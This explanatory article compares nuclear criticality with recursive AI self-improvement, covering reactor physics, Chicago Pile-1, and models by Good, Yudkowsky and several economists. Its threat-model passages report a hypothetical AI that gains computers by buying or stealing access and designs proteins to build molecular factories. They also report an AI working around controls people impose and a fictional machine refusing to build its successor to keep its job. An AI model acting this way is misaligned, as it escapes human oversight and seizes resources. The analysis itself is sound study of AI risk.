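# Nuclear Criticality as an Analogy for Recursive Self-Improvement in AI

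## How a reactor goes critical, and what is compared with it

Nuclear criticality is the condition in which a chain reaction sustains itself because each atom that splits causes, on average, exactly one more to split. Below that point, a heap of uranium is only faintly radioactive. Slightly above it, the reaction grows without outside help until something stops it. Several writers on artificial intelligence use this change as an analogy for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help more. They ask whether AI research has a similar threshold, above which each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of equal value. Much of the disagreement about the analogy depends on details of reactor physics.

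### Fission and the multiplication factor

A neutron is a particle with no electric charge, so it can enter the heavy nucleus at the centre of a uranium atom and sometimes split it in two, a process called fission. As Reed explains in *Piles of piles* (2020), a survey of early reactors, one fission releases millions of times more energy than any known chemical reaction. It also releases two or three neutrons. Each of these may split another nucleus, which releases more neutrons and creates a chain reaction.

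Many neutrons never split a nucleus. Some leak out through the surface of the material, and others are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. Absorption is a severe problem in natural uranium because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the form that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to capture the fast neutrons that fission emits. According to Reed, a slow neutron's chance of splitting a uranium-235 nucleus is over 200 times its chance of being captured by a uranium-238 nucleus, which is enough to make up for the rarity of uranium-235. The builders of the early reactors therefore spread lumps of uranium through a moderator, a material such as graphite that slows neutrons and absorbs few of them. They called the resulting stack a pile, the earlier word for a reactor.

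Nave, in *Control Rods for Fission Reactors*, defines the multiplication factor, k, as the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) equivalently defines it as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Since uranium-235 yields about 2.4 neutrons per fission, k could never exceed 2.4, and power reactors run with k very close to one. A pile is subcritical when k is below one, critical when it equals one and supercritical when it is above one. Adding uranium and graphite raises k because a larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface. Inserting a control rod, which contains a strong neutron absorber such as cadmium or boron, lowers k.

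### Below one and above one

Even a subcritical pile multiplies neutrons. Uranium nuclei occasionally split spontaneously, so every pile contains a weak neutron source. Suppose this source supplies 100 neutrons per generation and k is 0.9. Each batch of 100 gives rise to 90 neutrons in the next generation, 81 in the one after that, and so on towards zero. Because a new batch arrives every generation, the pile holds the newest 100 neutrons, 90 descended from the previous batch, 81 from the batch before that, and so on. The sum 1 + k + k² + … equals 1/(1 − k), which is ten when k is 0.9, so the pile settles at 1,000 neutrons. The US Department of Energy's training handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* gives the general rule that the steady neutron level is the source strength times 1/(1 − k).

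This multiplier climbs steeply as k nears one. It is ten at 0.9, a hundred at 0.99 and a thousand at 0.999. The group under the physicist Enrico Fermi that built Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, measured this rise as it added layers to the pile. Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) lists the readings from a piece of indium foil at the center, with the uranium's own stray neutrons as the only source. The reading was 42 counts a minute when the pile was 15 layers high, 4,400 at 51 layers and 12,400 at 54, so the last three layers nearly tripled it. The pile was still subcritical at layer 54. Its neutron level could rise only to a fixed limit, and would have fallen to zero without the source.

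When k is above one, the neutron population grows without limit. A pile that starts with N neutrons has N × k after one generation and N × kᵍ after g generations. The generation time, τ, is the average time from one neutron to the next neutron it gives rise to. Since g is the elapsed time divided by τ, the population grows exponentially at a rate of ln k / τ, where ln is the natural logarithm. For k just above one, ln k is approximately k − 1. A pile with k = 1.001 therefore needs about 693 generations to double its neutron population, and whether that is alarming depends on how long a generation lasts.

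### Prompt and delayed neutrons

Nearly all fission neutrons are prompt, meaning that they leave the splitting nucleus within about a ten-trillionth of a second. They take much longer to slow down and reach another nucleus. Nave uses a round figure of a thousandth of a second per generation, so 693 generations last 0.693 seconds. Many reactors are quicker. In BYU's *Lecture 19 notes*, from a course on reactors, the prompt generation lasts about 0.2 milliseconds. A k of 1.001 then multiplies the power 117-fold in one second, which is too fast for any operator to keep up with.

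Reactors are manageable because of a small minority of late neutrons. Some of the fragments that fission leaves behind are unstable, and a few of these emit a neutron when they decay. For uranium-235 such delayed neutrons make up 0.65% of the total. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, another part of the Department of Energy's training material, sorts the fragments that emit them into six groups, with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds. The average wait is about 12.5 seconds. *Generation Time*, from the same material, has a worked example with a prompt generation of 0.00005 seconds:

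0.9935 × 0.00005 s + 0.0065 × 12.5 s ≈ 0.0813 s

Delayed neutrons, about one in 150, lengthen the average generation more than a thousandfold. In Nave's example, with a 14-second delay, the doubling time rises from 0.693 to 63.8 seconds. In the BYU notes, growth in one second falls from 117-fold to 1.2%.

This holds only while the chain reaction depends on delayed neutrons. Once k exceeds one by about 0.65%, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the chain, and the reactor is prompt critical. In an example from a training page by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, k is 1.012 and the prompt cycle is 60 microseconds. Power rises more than sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and about 480-million-fold in a tenth of a second.

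Between critical and prompt critical, the growth rate rises faster than the excess of k over one. The German text *Die kontrollierte Kettenreaktion* (2012) derives an approximate growth rate of λρ/(β − ρ), where ρ is approximately that excess, β is the delayed fraction of 0.0065, and 1/λ is the average delay of about 13 seconds. As ρ approaches β, the denominator shrinks towards zero. With an excess of 0.0006, the power takes about 128 seconds to grow by a factor of e, or 2.718. With 0.003, a little under halfway to prompt critical, it takes about 15 seconds. With 0.005, about eight times the first excess, it takes about four seconds, so growth is some thirty times faster.

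### Chicago Pile-1

Fermi's group ran the experiment on 2 December 1942 in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium. The Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), which draws on interviews with those present, describes how the physicist George Weil pulled the last cadmium rod out in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off at a higher value, as it does in a subcritical pile. In mid-afternoon Weil pulled the rod out another foot, and this time the count kept rising, as Fermi had calculated it would.

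With all the cadmium out, Fermi put k at about 1.0006. That is 0.06% above critical, roughly a tenth of the way to prompt critical. At this k the neutron population needs about 1,155 generations to double, and the two generation times lead to very different machines:

| Neutrons in the chain | Average generation time | Doubling time at k = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only (hypothetical) | about 0.001 s | about 1.2 s |
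| Prompt and delayed | about 0.08 s | about 95 s |

Fermi's measurements fit the second row. In the report, the intensity doubles approximately "every minute", but the relaxation time, the time to grow by a factor of e, is given elsewhere as about two minutes, which means a doubling every 83 seconds. The intensity changed even more slowly closer to the critical point. With one of the rods a centimetre from that point, the relaxation time was about four hours. To hold the power steady, the operator only had to move a rod by a centimetre or two every so often, mostly to offset changes in air pressure.

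*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, gives a more dramatic account in which the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold (14 doublings make 16,384). The duration, at least, has official support. The Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* reports that the reaction became self-sustaining at 3:25 p.m. and ended at 3:53, and Argonne National Laboratory's *7 things you might not know about the world's first nuclear reactor* also gives 28 minutes. But a footnote in *The First Reactor* moves the accepted starting time to 3:36, which leaves 17 minutes, and *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (Physics Today, 2015) reports that the pile was critical for just 4.5 minutes. Accounts also differ on how the run ended. According to the Department's histories, Fermi ordered a rod back in, but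 according to Fermi's own report, the automatic safety device tripped.

The figure of 16,000-fold growth is harder to defend. Its two-minute doubling time is probably Fermi's two-minute relaxation time mislabeled, and at the rate Fermi gave, 28 minutes would mean growth of more than a million-fold. The final power also limits the possible rise. The accounts agree that it was about half a watt, which is about 2.2 million counts a minute by Fermi's formula for converting foil counts to watts. A 16,000-fold rise to that level would have had to start at about 130 counts, the reading when the pile was only 24 layers high. The finished pile had 57 layers, and the reading at layer 54 was already 12,400; half a watt is only about 175 times that. By the afternoon of the run, with the rod a foot short of its final position, the pile should have been closer to critical than it was at layer 54, so it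 would have started from a higher level and had less room to rise. Growth during the run was therefore more likely tens-fold than thousands-fold. Twenty-eight minutes could still be right if Weil left part of the rod inside, since k would then have been below 1.0006 and the rise slower.

### Why a reactor is not a bomb

A nuclear weapon has to multiply on prompt neutrons alone, a condition that reactor operators avoid. *Critical Assemblies* (2021), a history of wartime experiments at Los Alamos, contrasts this with the early reactors, which all ran in a state that depended on delayed neutrons. A weapon also needs different material. Power-reactor fuel is only 2–3% uranium-235, by Nave's figures, whereas highly enriched uranium in a good arrangement might bring k near its maximum of 2.4. A bomb has no moderator, so its neutrons stay fast and a generation takes less than a millionth of a second.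 If k is 2, eighty generations are enough to split about half a kilogram of uranium. Eighty doublings at the pace of Chicago Pile-1 would take two hours.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* puts the margin between a useful reactor and one that explodes at slightly more than half a percent, the gap between critical and prompt critical. The gap is real, but "explodes" is too strong if it suggests a nuclear blast. According to Reed, a reactor cannot become a bomb, because the reaction is far too slow and the pile would melt long before it blew up. Some research reactors go prompt critical on purpose, such as the TRIGA type cited by the IAEA, whose specially designed fuel lets operators fire it in short pulses. Ordinary control is lost at prompt criticality, and the result can range from a harmless pulse to a wrecked reactor, depending on the fuel and on how the reactor responds as it heats up.

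### The comparison with AI

Recursive self-improvement is any process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. Humans may still take part, as long as some of the gain in AI feeds back into improving AI. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) describes it as a chain reaction of improvements.

An improvement to AI corresponds to a neutron. Better AI makes AI research more productive, which leads to further improvements, but these also tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The counterpart of k is the loop gain, which is the strength of the feedback from AI capability to AI research divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. With a loop gain below one, AI multiplies the efforts of human researchers much as a subcritical pile multiplies the neutrons from its source, and each round of improvement adds less progress than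 the last. With a loop gain above one, acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would speed up even if human labour, computing power and every other outside input stayed fixed. The pace of that acceleration would depend on how long each round of improvement takes.

| Nuclear term | Proposed AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Neutron | An improvement to AI |
| Outside neutron source | Human research effort and other outside inputs |
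| Multiplication factor, k | Loop gain |
| Subcritical (k below one) | AI speeds up research, but acceleration depends on growing outside inputs |
| Critical (k equal to one) | The threshold: a loop gain of exactly one |
| Supercritical (k above one) | Self-sustaining acceleration |
| Generation time | Time from an AI improvement to the further improvement it helps to make |
| Delayed neutrons | No settled counterpart; slow steps such as long training runs or chip manufacture are candidates |
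| Prompt critical | Acceleration that the fast steps, such as writing better software, can sustain alone |

This comparison is easy to confuse with another one about the history of weapons. Grace points out that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent, and that by 1960 the ratio had reached five million. That leap came from replacing chemical energy with nuclear energy, a natural source of a very different scale, with no source in between, and Grace sees no obvious parallel in AI. The analogy with recursive self-improvement concerns a single pile. People assemble it brick by brick at their own speed, but past a certain size it changes much faster than they can add bricks.

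## The case that AI self-improvement has a critical point

Eight years after Fermi's experiment, the mathematician Alan Turing compared the mind to an atomic pile in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He was answering an objection from Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on computing, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On that view, a machine given an idea responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. A neutron entering a pile below critical size also causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance would probably keep growing until it destroyed the pile.

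Turing suggested that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. In a small proportion of minds, one idea may grow into a whole theory of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. Animal minds seemed clearly subcritical to him. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" He offered no measurements and described the passage as a recitation "tending to produce belief", not as a convincing argument.

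In this cascade, ideas lead to more ideas, but they don't enlarge the mind that has them, just as neutrons add no uranium to a pile. A supercritical machine of this kind would be prolific but no better at thinking at the end of the cascade than at the start.

Muehlhauser (2012) quotes a closer forerunner of the self-improvement argument in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on dangerous AI. In lectures in December 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that automata below a "critical size" can only build automata simpler than themselves. Above that size, the process could become "explosive", with each automaton producing others that are more complex and have greater potential. Here machines build machines, and the threshold applies to the machine doing the building. But von Neumann was comparing the complexity of parent and offspring, while the k of a pile compares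 the numbers of neutrons in successive generations.

### Good's machine that designs machines

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the argument depends on an implicit assumption that the design step can repeat, with each machine designing the next.

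Good adds to Turing's cascade the idea that its products change the thing that produces them. He also considers a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replies that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. The argument is the same whether the better machine is a new one or the old one rebuilt.

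Good states some of his assumptions explicitly. One is that going from human-level intelligence to far beyond it is cheap. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agrees that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thinks it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. He also says that an ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

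Good's argument for an explosion also needs an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that the gains do not shrink from one machine to the next. Suppose a new machine gains 10 points on some scale of ability, and each gain makes possible another gain 0.8 times as large. The gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, as Good's argument requires, yet the total never exceeds 50 points. If each gain is instead 1.2 times the last, twenty rounds add nearly 1,900 points and the total grows without limit. Without the further assumption, the argument shows at most that improvement continues.

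The missing premise is that an increase in a system's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes it as the key issue and then illustrates it with Chicago Pile-1. The equal increase in the thesis corresponds to a multiplication factor, k, of exactly one in the pile.

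### Yudkowsky's multiplication factor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had been using the pile in this way for several years. His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), drafted by 2007, tells the story of Fermi's pile and argues that an AI might likewise make a huge jump in intelligence after reaching a critical threshold. He developed the comparison in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the essays. "Foom" is their word for an AI that rapidly improves its own abilities. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses a set of tools to improve those same tools until it can take over most industries. He argued that bursts of mutual improvement are common but usually run out quickly. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team pioneered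 the mouse and hypertext in the 1960s while trying to build tools that would help build better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, one of the essays in the debate, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that an AI could succeed where Engelbart's team failed because of a difference in k. A cycle, in which a process's output becomes its input, can produce a sudden change even though it looks regular. A pile with a k of 0.9994 behaves very differently from one with a k of 1.0006, although the two may differ by only a few inches of control rod. Similarly, a team of toolmakers and a runaway AI could both have a loop of self-improvement, with k below one for the team and above one for the AI.

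The essay calls the analogy "inexact" because neutrons are interchangeable, whereas a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to find a new one each time. An AI's growth would therefore be less smooth than a nuclear pile's. But if improvements lead to further improvements regularly enough, one can still ignore the detail and ask what the AI's average multiplication factor is.

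Another essay from the debate, Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), explains the loop through compound interest. A $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year keeps paying $500 if the owner spends the interest. If the owner reinvests it at the same rate, the yearly interest reaches about $5,700 after fifty years. The loop changes the equation from y = F(t), where progress y depends on time, to dy/dt = F(y), where the speed of progress depends on the progress already made. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky adds that most AIs with such a loop would not take off. His example is the self-optimising compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions and can streamline its own code. The streamlined copy runs faster but finds the same optimisations as before, so the gains stop.

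By 2013 the pile had become the starting point for three scenarios. Yudkowsky describes k as the "return on investment" for neutrons and asks what the return on investment would be for intelligence that goes into improving intelligence:

| Scenario | k | Reason to expect it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | Below one | The easy discoveries are gone, and each further gain costs exponentially more computing | Self-improvement stalls, and people remain cheaper than AI for most skilled work |
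| Combustion | Slightly above one | The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially | Growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more work |
| Explosion | Well above one on the fast steps alone | An AI can improve its own software and hardware, which people have never been able to do with their brains | One AI improves enormously in a short time |

The scenario in which self-improvement fizzles out depends on logarithmic returns. If an amount of work w yields a gain of log(w), reinvesting that gain yields log(w + log(w)). With natural logarithms and w at 1,000, reinvesting raises the gain from 6.908 to only 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

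In the combustion scenario, which Yudkowsky attributes tentatively to Hanson, human civilisation is already slightly supercritical, so a k above one can't be enough to produce an explosion. Yudkowsky argues that an explosion depends on prompt criticality, the point at which a pile's chain reaction can grow without waiting for delayed neutrons. A "prompt critical" AI could reinvest its gains by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing access to more computers, without waiting for new chip factories. In the scenario, it would then be clever enough to design proteins, order them from laboratories that deliver within days, and use them to build molecular factories and faster processors.

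According to a footnote in the report, the pile is only a simple process to start from, and no argument by analogy is intended. The report also describes AI as more worrying than uranium because an AI pursuing a goal may work around whatever people put in its way, whereas the bricks in a pile don't push a control rod back out.

Yudkowsky returned to the numbers in a later discussion with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI to become more useful along fairly smooth trends, with no odd behaviour near a critical threshold. Yudkowsky replied that even simple, continuous models of self-improvement do behave oddly there, because a k of 0.999 and a k of 1.001 lead to hugely different outputs. He accepted that any transformative system would have forerunners, just as physicists had experimented with nuclear systems before Chicago Pile-1, but those earlier systems produced little net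 power.

The newest version of the argument comes from the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. If Anyone Builds It, the book's online supplement, says that a heap with a multiplication factor under 100% is "a warm pile of bricks", while one above 100% keeps getting more radioactive and does not behave like the smaller heaps people may have tested. In an invented dialogue, one speaker objects that every such process eventually reaches a limit. The other replies that the limit need not be low, since a bullet's speed is also limited but is still high enough to pierce skin.

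### The argument as a series of premises

Put together, these texts support the following argument:

1. AI research is intellectual work, so a sufficiently capable AI can do it.
2. A better AI is a better researcher, so improvements to AI lead to further improvements.
3. As AI systems become more capable and take over more of the research, k rises. Here k is the average number of further improvements, of equal value, that each improvement leads to.
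4. k passes one before improvements become too hard to find.
5. k stays above one for many rounds.
6. Each round takes far less time than the human research that came before.
7. At some point, therefore, AI progress no longer depends on outside effort, and it goes far beyond human ability in a short time.

Any machine that meets Good's definition satisfies the first premise, and the second is hard to deny for such a machine. The compiler shows why k might start low and then rise. A program that can improve only one part of its design runs out of improvements to make there and then depends on people for the rest. A system that can work on every part is less likely to get stuck in this way.

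The case depends mostly on the claim that k rises above one, and the main evidence for it is human evolution. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky suggests that in our ancestors one mental improvement led to another, perhaps from modelling other minds to language, politics and competition in wit, while in chimpanzees the cascade never began. Yudkowsky adds, while calling the point greatly oversimplified, that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If so, better brains did not become steeply harder to find over that range, which counts against the fizzle. But natural selection acted on those brains from outside the whole time, much as a neutron source feeds a subcritical pile. The fossil record is therefore some evidence of how fast improvements get harder to find, but little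 evidence of whether each one causes more than one other. Human evolution is also a single case, as the 2008 essay acknowledges.

The conclusion is about what AI can eventually do, and AI could become dangerous by another route. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger describe the argument as a reply to people who thought AI could never exceed humans by much. They still consider it correct, but add that an AI built by deep learning, the method behind today's systems, might become powerful enough to kill everyone before it does much to improve itself. A reader disputed this account of the argument's purpose and pointed out that MIRI, under its earlier name, had itself planned to build a self-improving "seed AI", a small program that understands and rewrites its own code. Soares and Bensinger agree that a seed AI was Yudkowsky's leading guess before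 deep learning succeeded.

### What follows from k alone

People usually take the analogy to support three claims about AI: that its behaviour would change sharply when a smoothly changing quantity crossed a threshold, that growth would then be faster than the research that led up to it, and that experience below the threshold is a poor guide to what happens above it. A multiplication factor k above one does not fully establish any of them.

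**A sharp change at a smooth threshold.** Here k does much of the work. A small, steady increase in k is enough to turn a process that dies out into one that grows without limit, and no new ingredient has to arrive at the threshold. But nothing jumps at the moment k passes one. The difference builds up over many generations, as it does in two piles that each start with 1,000 neutrons and have no outside source:

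| Generations | Neutrons at k = 0.999 | Neutrons at k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | 1,020 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 2,717 |
| 10,000 | fewer than one | about 22 million |

At Chicago Pile-1's average of about 0.08 seconds per generation, ten thousand generations take some 13 minutes. If a round of AI improvement took three months, five years would hold only twenty rounds, and the two values of k would be almost impossible to tell apart. Values of 0.8 and 1.2 would be easy to distinguish, because the twentieth round would bring about a hundredth of the original improvement at 0.8 and 38 times as much at 1.2. A sudden change in AI therefore requires very short rounds or a k that moves well clear of one. On this argument, k would keep moving because each improvement makes the AI a better researcher. That assumes k rises with capability, and the pile is not evidence for this, because extra neutrons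 left its k almost unchanged.

The multiplication factor, k, contains no unit of time, so how fast growth is at a given k depends on how long a generation lasts, as it did in Chicago Pile-1. The same is true of economies in the combustion scenario, where a civilisation with a k slightly above one can take decades to double its output. The claim that AI self-improvement would be fast depends entirely on short rounds of improvement, which is why the explosion scenario has the AI begin with software and existing computers. If the rounds that matter include long training runs or new chip factories, k can exceed one while growth stays slow enough for people to follow.

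Anyone who judged Chicago Pile-1 only by how its neutron count levelled off after each early withdrawal of the rod would have wrongly expected the count to level off after the last withdrawal too. It levels off only while k is below 1. Someone who knew the theory could have used the same counts to tell how close the pile was to critical, because the level at which each one settled depended on k. A system's output below the threshold is therefore misleading only to observers who cannot work out k from it.

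Observers of AI may be in that position. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* describes someone who turns a potato and an hour's labour into a potato clock and sells it for two potatoes. An economist can watch this cycle repeat and measure its return, but discoveries are all different and have no common unit for counting how many it takes to produce the next. Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, economists did not try to explain where discoveries come from. Readers replied that the field of endogenous growth theory does this, and he added a note to the essay acknowledging it.

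## The case that the threshold is a balance of feedback and diminishing returns

Discoveries have no common unit, so economists working in endogenous growth theory, the field that Yudkowsky's readers pointed to, measure each one only by how much it raises productivity. A better training method and a faster piece of code count as equal if each lets a developer build the same AI with 5% less computing. Economists and modellers have used this approach to work out where a threshold for AI would lie. Like Yudkowsky, they put it at a multiplication factor of one, but they treat that factor as the result of two opposing effects, feedback and diminishing returns, which both have to be measured. In their models, the factor could stay below one even if AI took over all AI research.

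Good thought an intelligence explosion would be certain once machines surpassed people at all intellectual work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that one may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the feedback loop has to wait for something AI can't supply. The paper therefore distinguishes AI that can do research as well and as cheaply as people from self-sustaining acceleration. Two of its nine authors work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In a METR note, they explain that they avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback, and others only to feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential or fully autonomous growth.

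### The Jones equation

The models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research adds to technology:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and Ȧ is discovery, the amount that research adds to A per year. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for researchers' productivity. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues take A to be algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700, which is one simple measure of the rise in A.

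The exponent λ, which is at most one, allows for what Forethought calls the "stepping-on-toes" effect: people who do research at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress per year. The exponent β is above zero and stands for "fishing out", the tendency of later ideas to be harder to find. (Neither letter has anything to do with the λ and β of reactor physics.)

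Both exponents describe elasticities, meaning the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. Increasing labour by 1% raises discovery by λ%, and increasing existing efficiency by 1% raises it by (1 − β)%.

Suppose β is 0.6, so that the elasticity of discovery to past progress is 0.4. When efficiency doubles, discovery rises by a factor of only 2^0.4, or about 1.32, so efficiency's growth rate falls by about a third. If the number of researchers stays fixed and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes a year and a half, the third 2.3 years and the tenth about 42 years. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity of discovery to past progress is well below one.

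Growth can hold steady only if the research workforce keeps growing. Growth in labour pushes the growth rate of A up by λ times the growth of L, while fishing out pulls it down by β times the growth of A. The two cancel when

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of L

According to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022), the essence of the theory is that long-run growth equals the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth of research effort. Growth in the research workforce plays the same role as the outside neutron source in a subcritical pile. If the workforce stopped growing, progress would continue but keep slowing.

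### Closing the loop through AI capability

Only people do research in this version of the equation. Cunningham and colleagues add AI by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine how capable AI systems are, and that capable systems help people make further discoveries. Training compute stays fixed for now. A gain in efficiency therefore affects later discovery directly, through fishing out, and indirectly, through better AI.

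The strength of the indirect route is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose 1% more efficiency makes AI 1.5% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable raises discovery by 0.3%. Then 1% more efficiency raises discovery by 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45% through AI. Let p stand for the direct elasticity, which was 0.4 in the example above, and q for the strength of the route through AI. Their sum is the total elasticity of discovery to efficiency, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

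p + q > 1

The threshold is one because the growth rate equals discovery divided by efficiency. When efficiency rises by 1%, discovery has to rise by at least 1% to keep the growth rate from falling. With p at 0.4 and q at 0.45, p + q is 0.85, so growth slows despite the help from AI. If AI that is 1% more capable raised discovery by 0.5% instead of 0.3%, q would be 0.75 and p + q would be 1.15, which is above the threshold.

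| Total elasticity, p + q | Growth rate each time efficiency doubles | Path of efficiency, with outside inputs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Falls by 10% | Slower than exponential; progress fizzles out |
| 1 | Stays the same | Exponential |
| 1.15 | Rises by 11% | Self-sustaining acceleration |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the middle case as a knife-edge, since nothing in the equation keeps the total at exactly one. The total can also change over time. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, for example, so if AI became more capable while the number of chips stayed the same, it would eventually have more ideas than it could test. The elasticity of discovery to capability would then fall, which might bring the total back below one. A shortage of human judgement or good training data could have the same effect. The condition therefore applies only to a given moment, and an explosion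 would also require k to stay above one for many rounds.

### Full automation and the threshold

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Each time better algorithms halve the compute needed to run an AI researcher, those computers can support twice as many. Forethought substitutes this workforce for L in the Jones equation, which raises the exponent on A from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above one only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.

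With β at 0.6 and λ at 0.5, the exponent is 0.9. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, but they make only 1.87 times as much progress per year, so the growth rate falls by about 7% per doubling even though AI does all the work. With λ at 0.8, the exponent is 1.2, and the growth rate rises by about 15% per doubling. The only difference between the two cases is how much the researchers get in one another's way.

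The condition λ > β is the same as λ/β > 1. In steady growth, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour, so historical data can show whether the ratio exceeds 1 without separate estimates of λ and β. Epoch AI's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional method. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the inputs to research, returns to research appear strong enough for an explosion once AI does all of it. For example, if efficiency tripled every year while research inputs doubled, the ratio would be ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

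Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that these models let enough weak researchers replace any strong one. For example, the models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and tracks both the share of tasks that AI can do and how much work AI does on them per unit of computing. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another.

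An extreme case, in which research moves only as fast as its slowest task, shows why AI has to improve both in the share of tasks it can do and in how efficiently it does them. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and AI can do 90% of the tasks. The humans all move to the remaining 10% and finish them ten times as fast. The laboratory then does the work of at most 1,000 researchers, however efficient its AI becomes. Now suppose that AI learns to do nearly every task but gets no more efficient, and that the laboratory's computers supply as much work as 200 researchers. The laboratory can then do the work of at most 300 researchers, because the same computing power is spread over more tasks.

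Tadepalli defines a return for each kind of improvement. The return on efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The return on capability is the number of times the ceiling imposed by human-only tasks (1,000 researchers in the example) doubles for the same increase in effort. Both returns must exceed one for acceleration to sustain itself, so the smaller one corresponds to k. AI never takes over every task in this model, but progress still accelerates if the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough. Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't require complete automation, which in the Jones model is not enough on its own to cross it.

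### Burtsev's reproduction number

Epidemiologists track an outbreak with a reproduction number, the average number of people that each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives one for AI research. The model measures progress by the cost of carrying out a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. Its variable x is the logarithm of how many times cheaper those tasks have become, so a rise of 0.01 in x is an improvement of about 1%. Progress follows the equation

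ẋ = r × f(x) × e^Φ

where r is the baseline pace of research, f(x) is how productive direct research still is after progress x, and e^Φ is the boost from AI. The reproduction number depends on how f and Φ change as x rises:

reproduction number = χ × a / σ

- **Recursive gain, a,** is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later research if laboratories could put everything it produced to use.
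- **Operational closure, χ,** is the fraction of that potential gain, between zero and one, that gets through testing, training and deployment and into the next system.
- **Frontier hardening, σ,** is the percentage by which a 1% improvement lowers the productivity of further direct research because the remaining problems are harder.

Suppose a laboratory makes a lucky find that puts it 1% ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Its remaining problems are now harder, which slows its progress by σ percent, but its AI is also better, which speeds its progress up by χ × a percent. The lead widens with each round of development if the speed-up is bigger than the slowdown, and shrinks toward zero if it is smaller.

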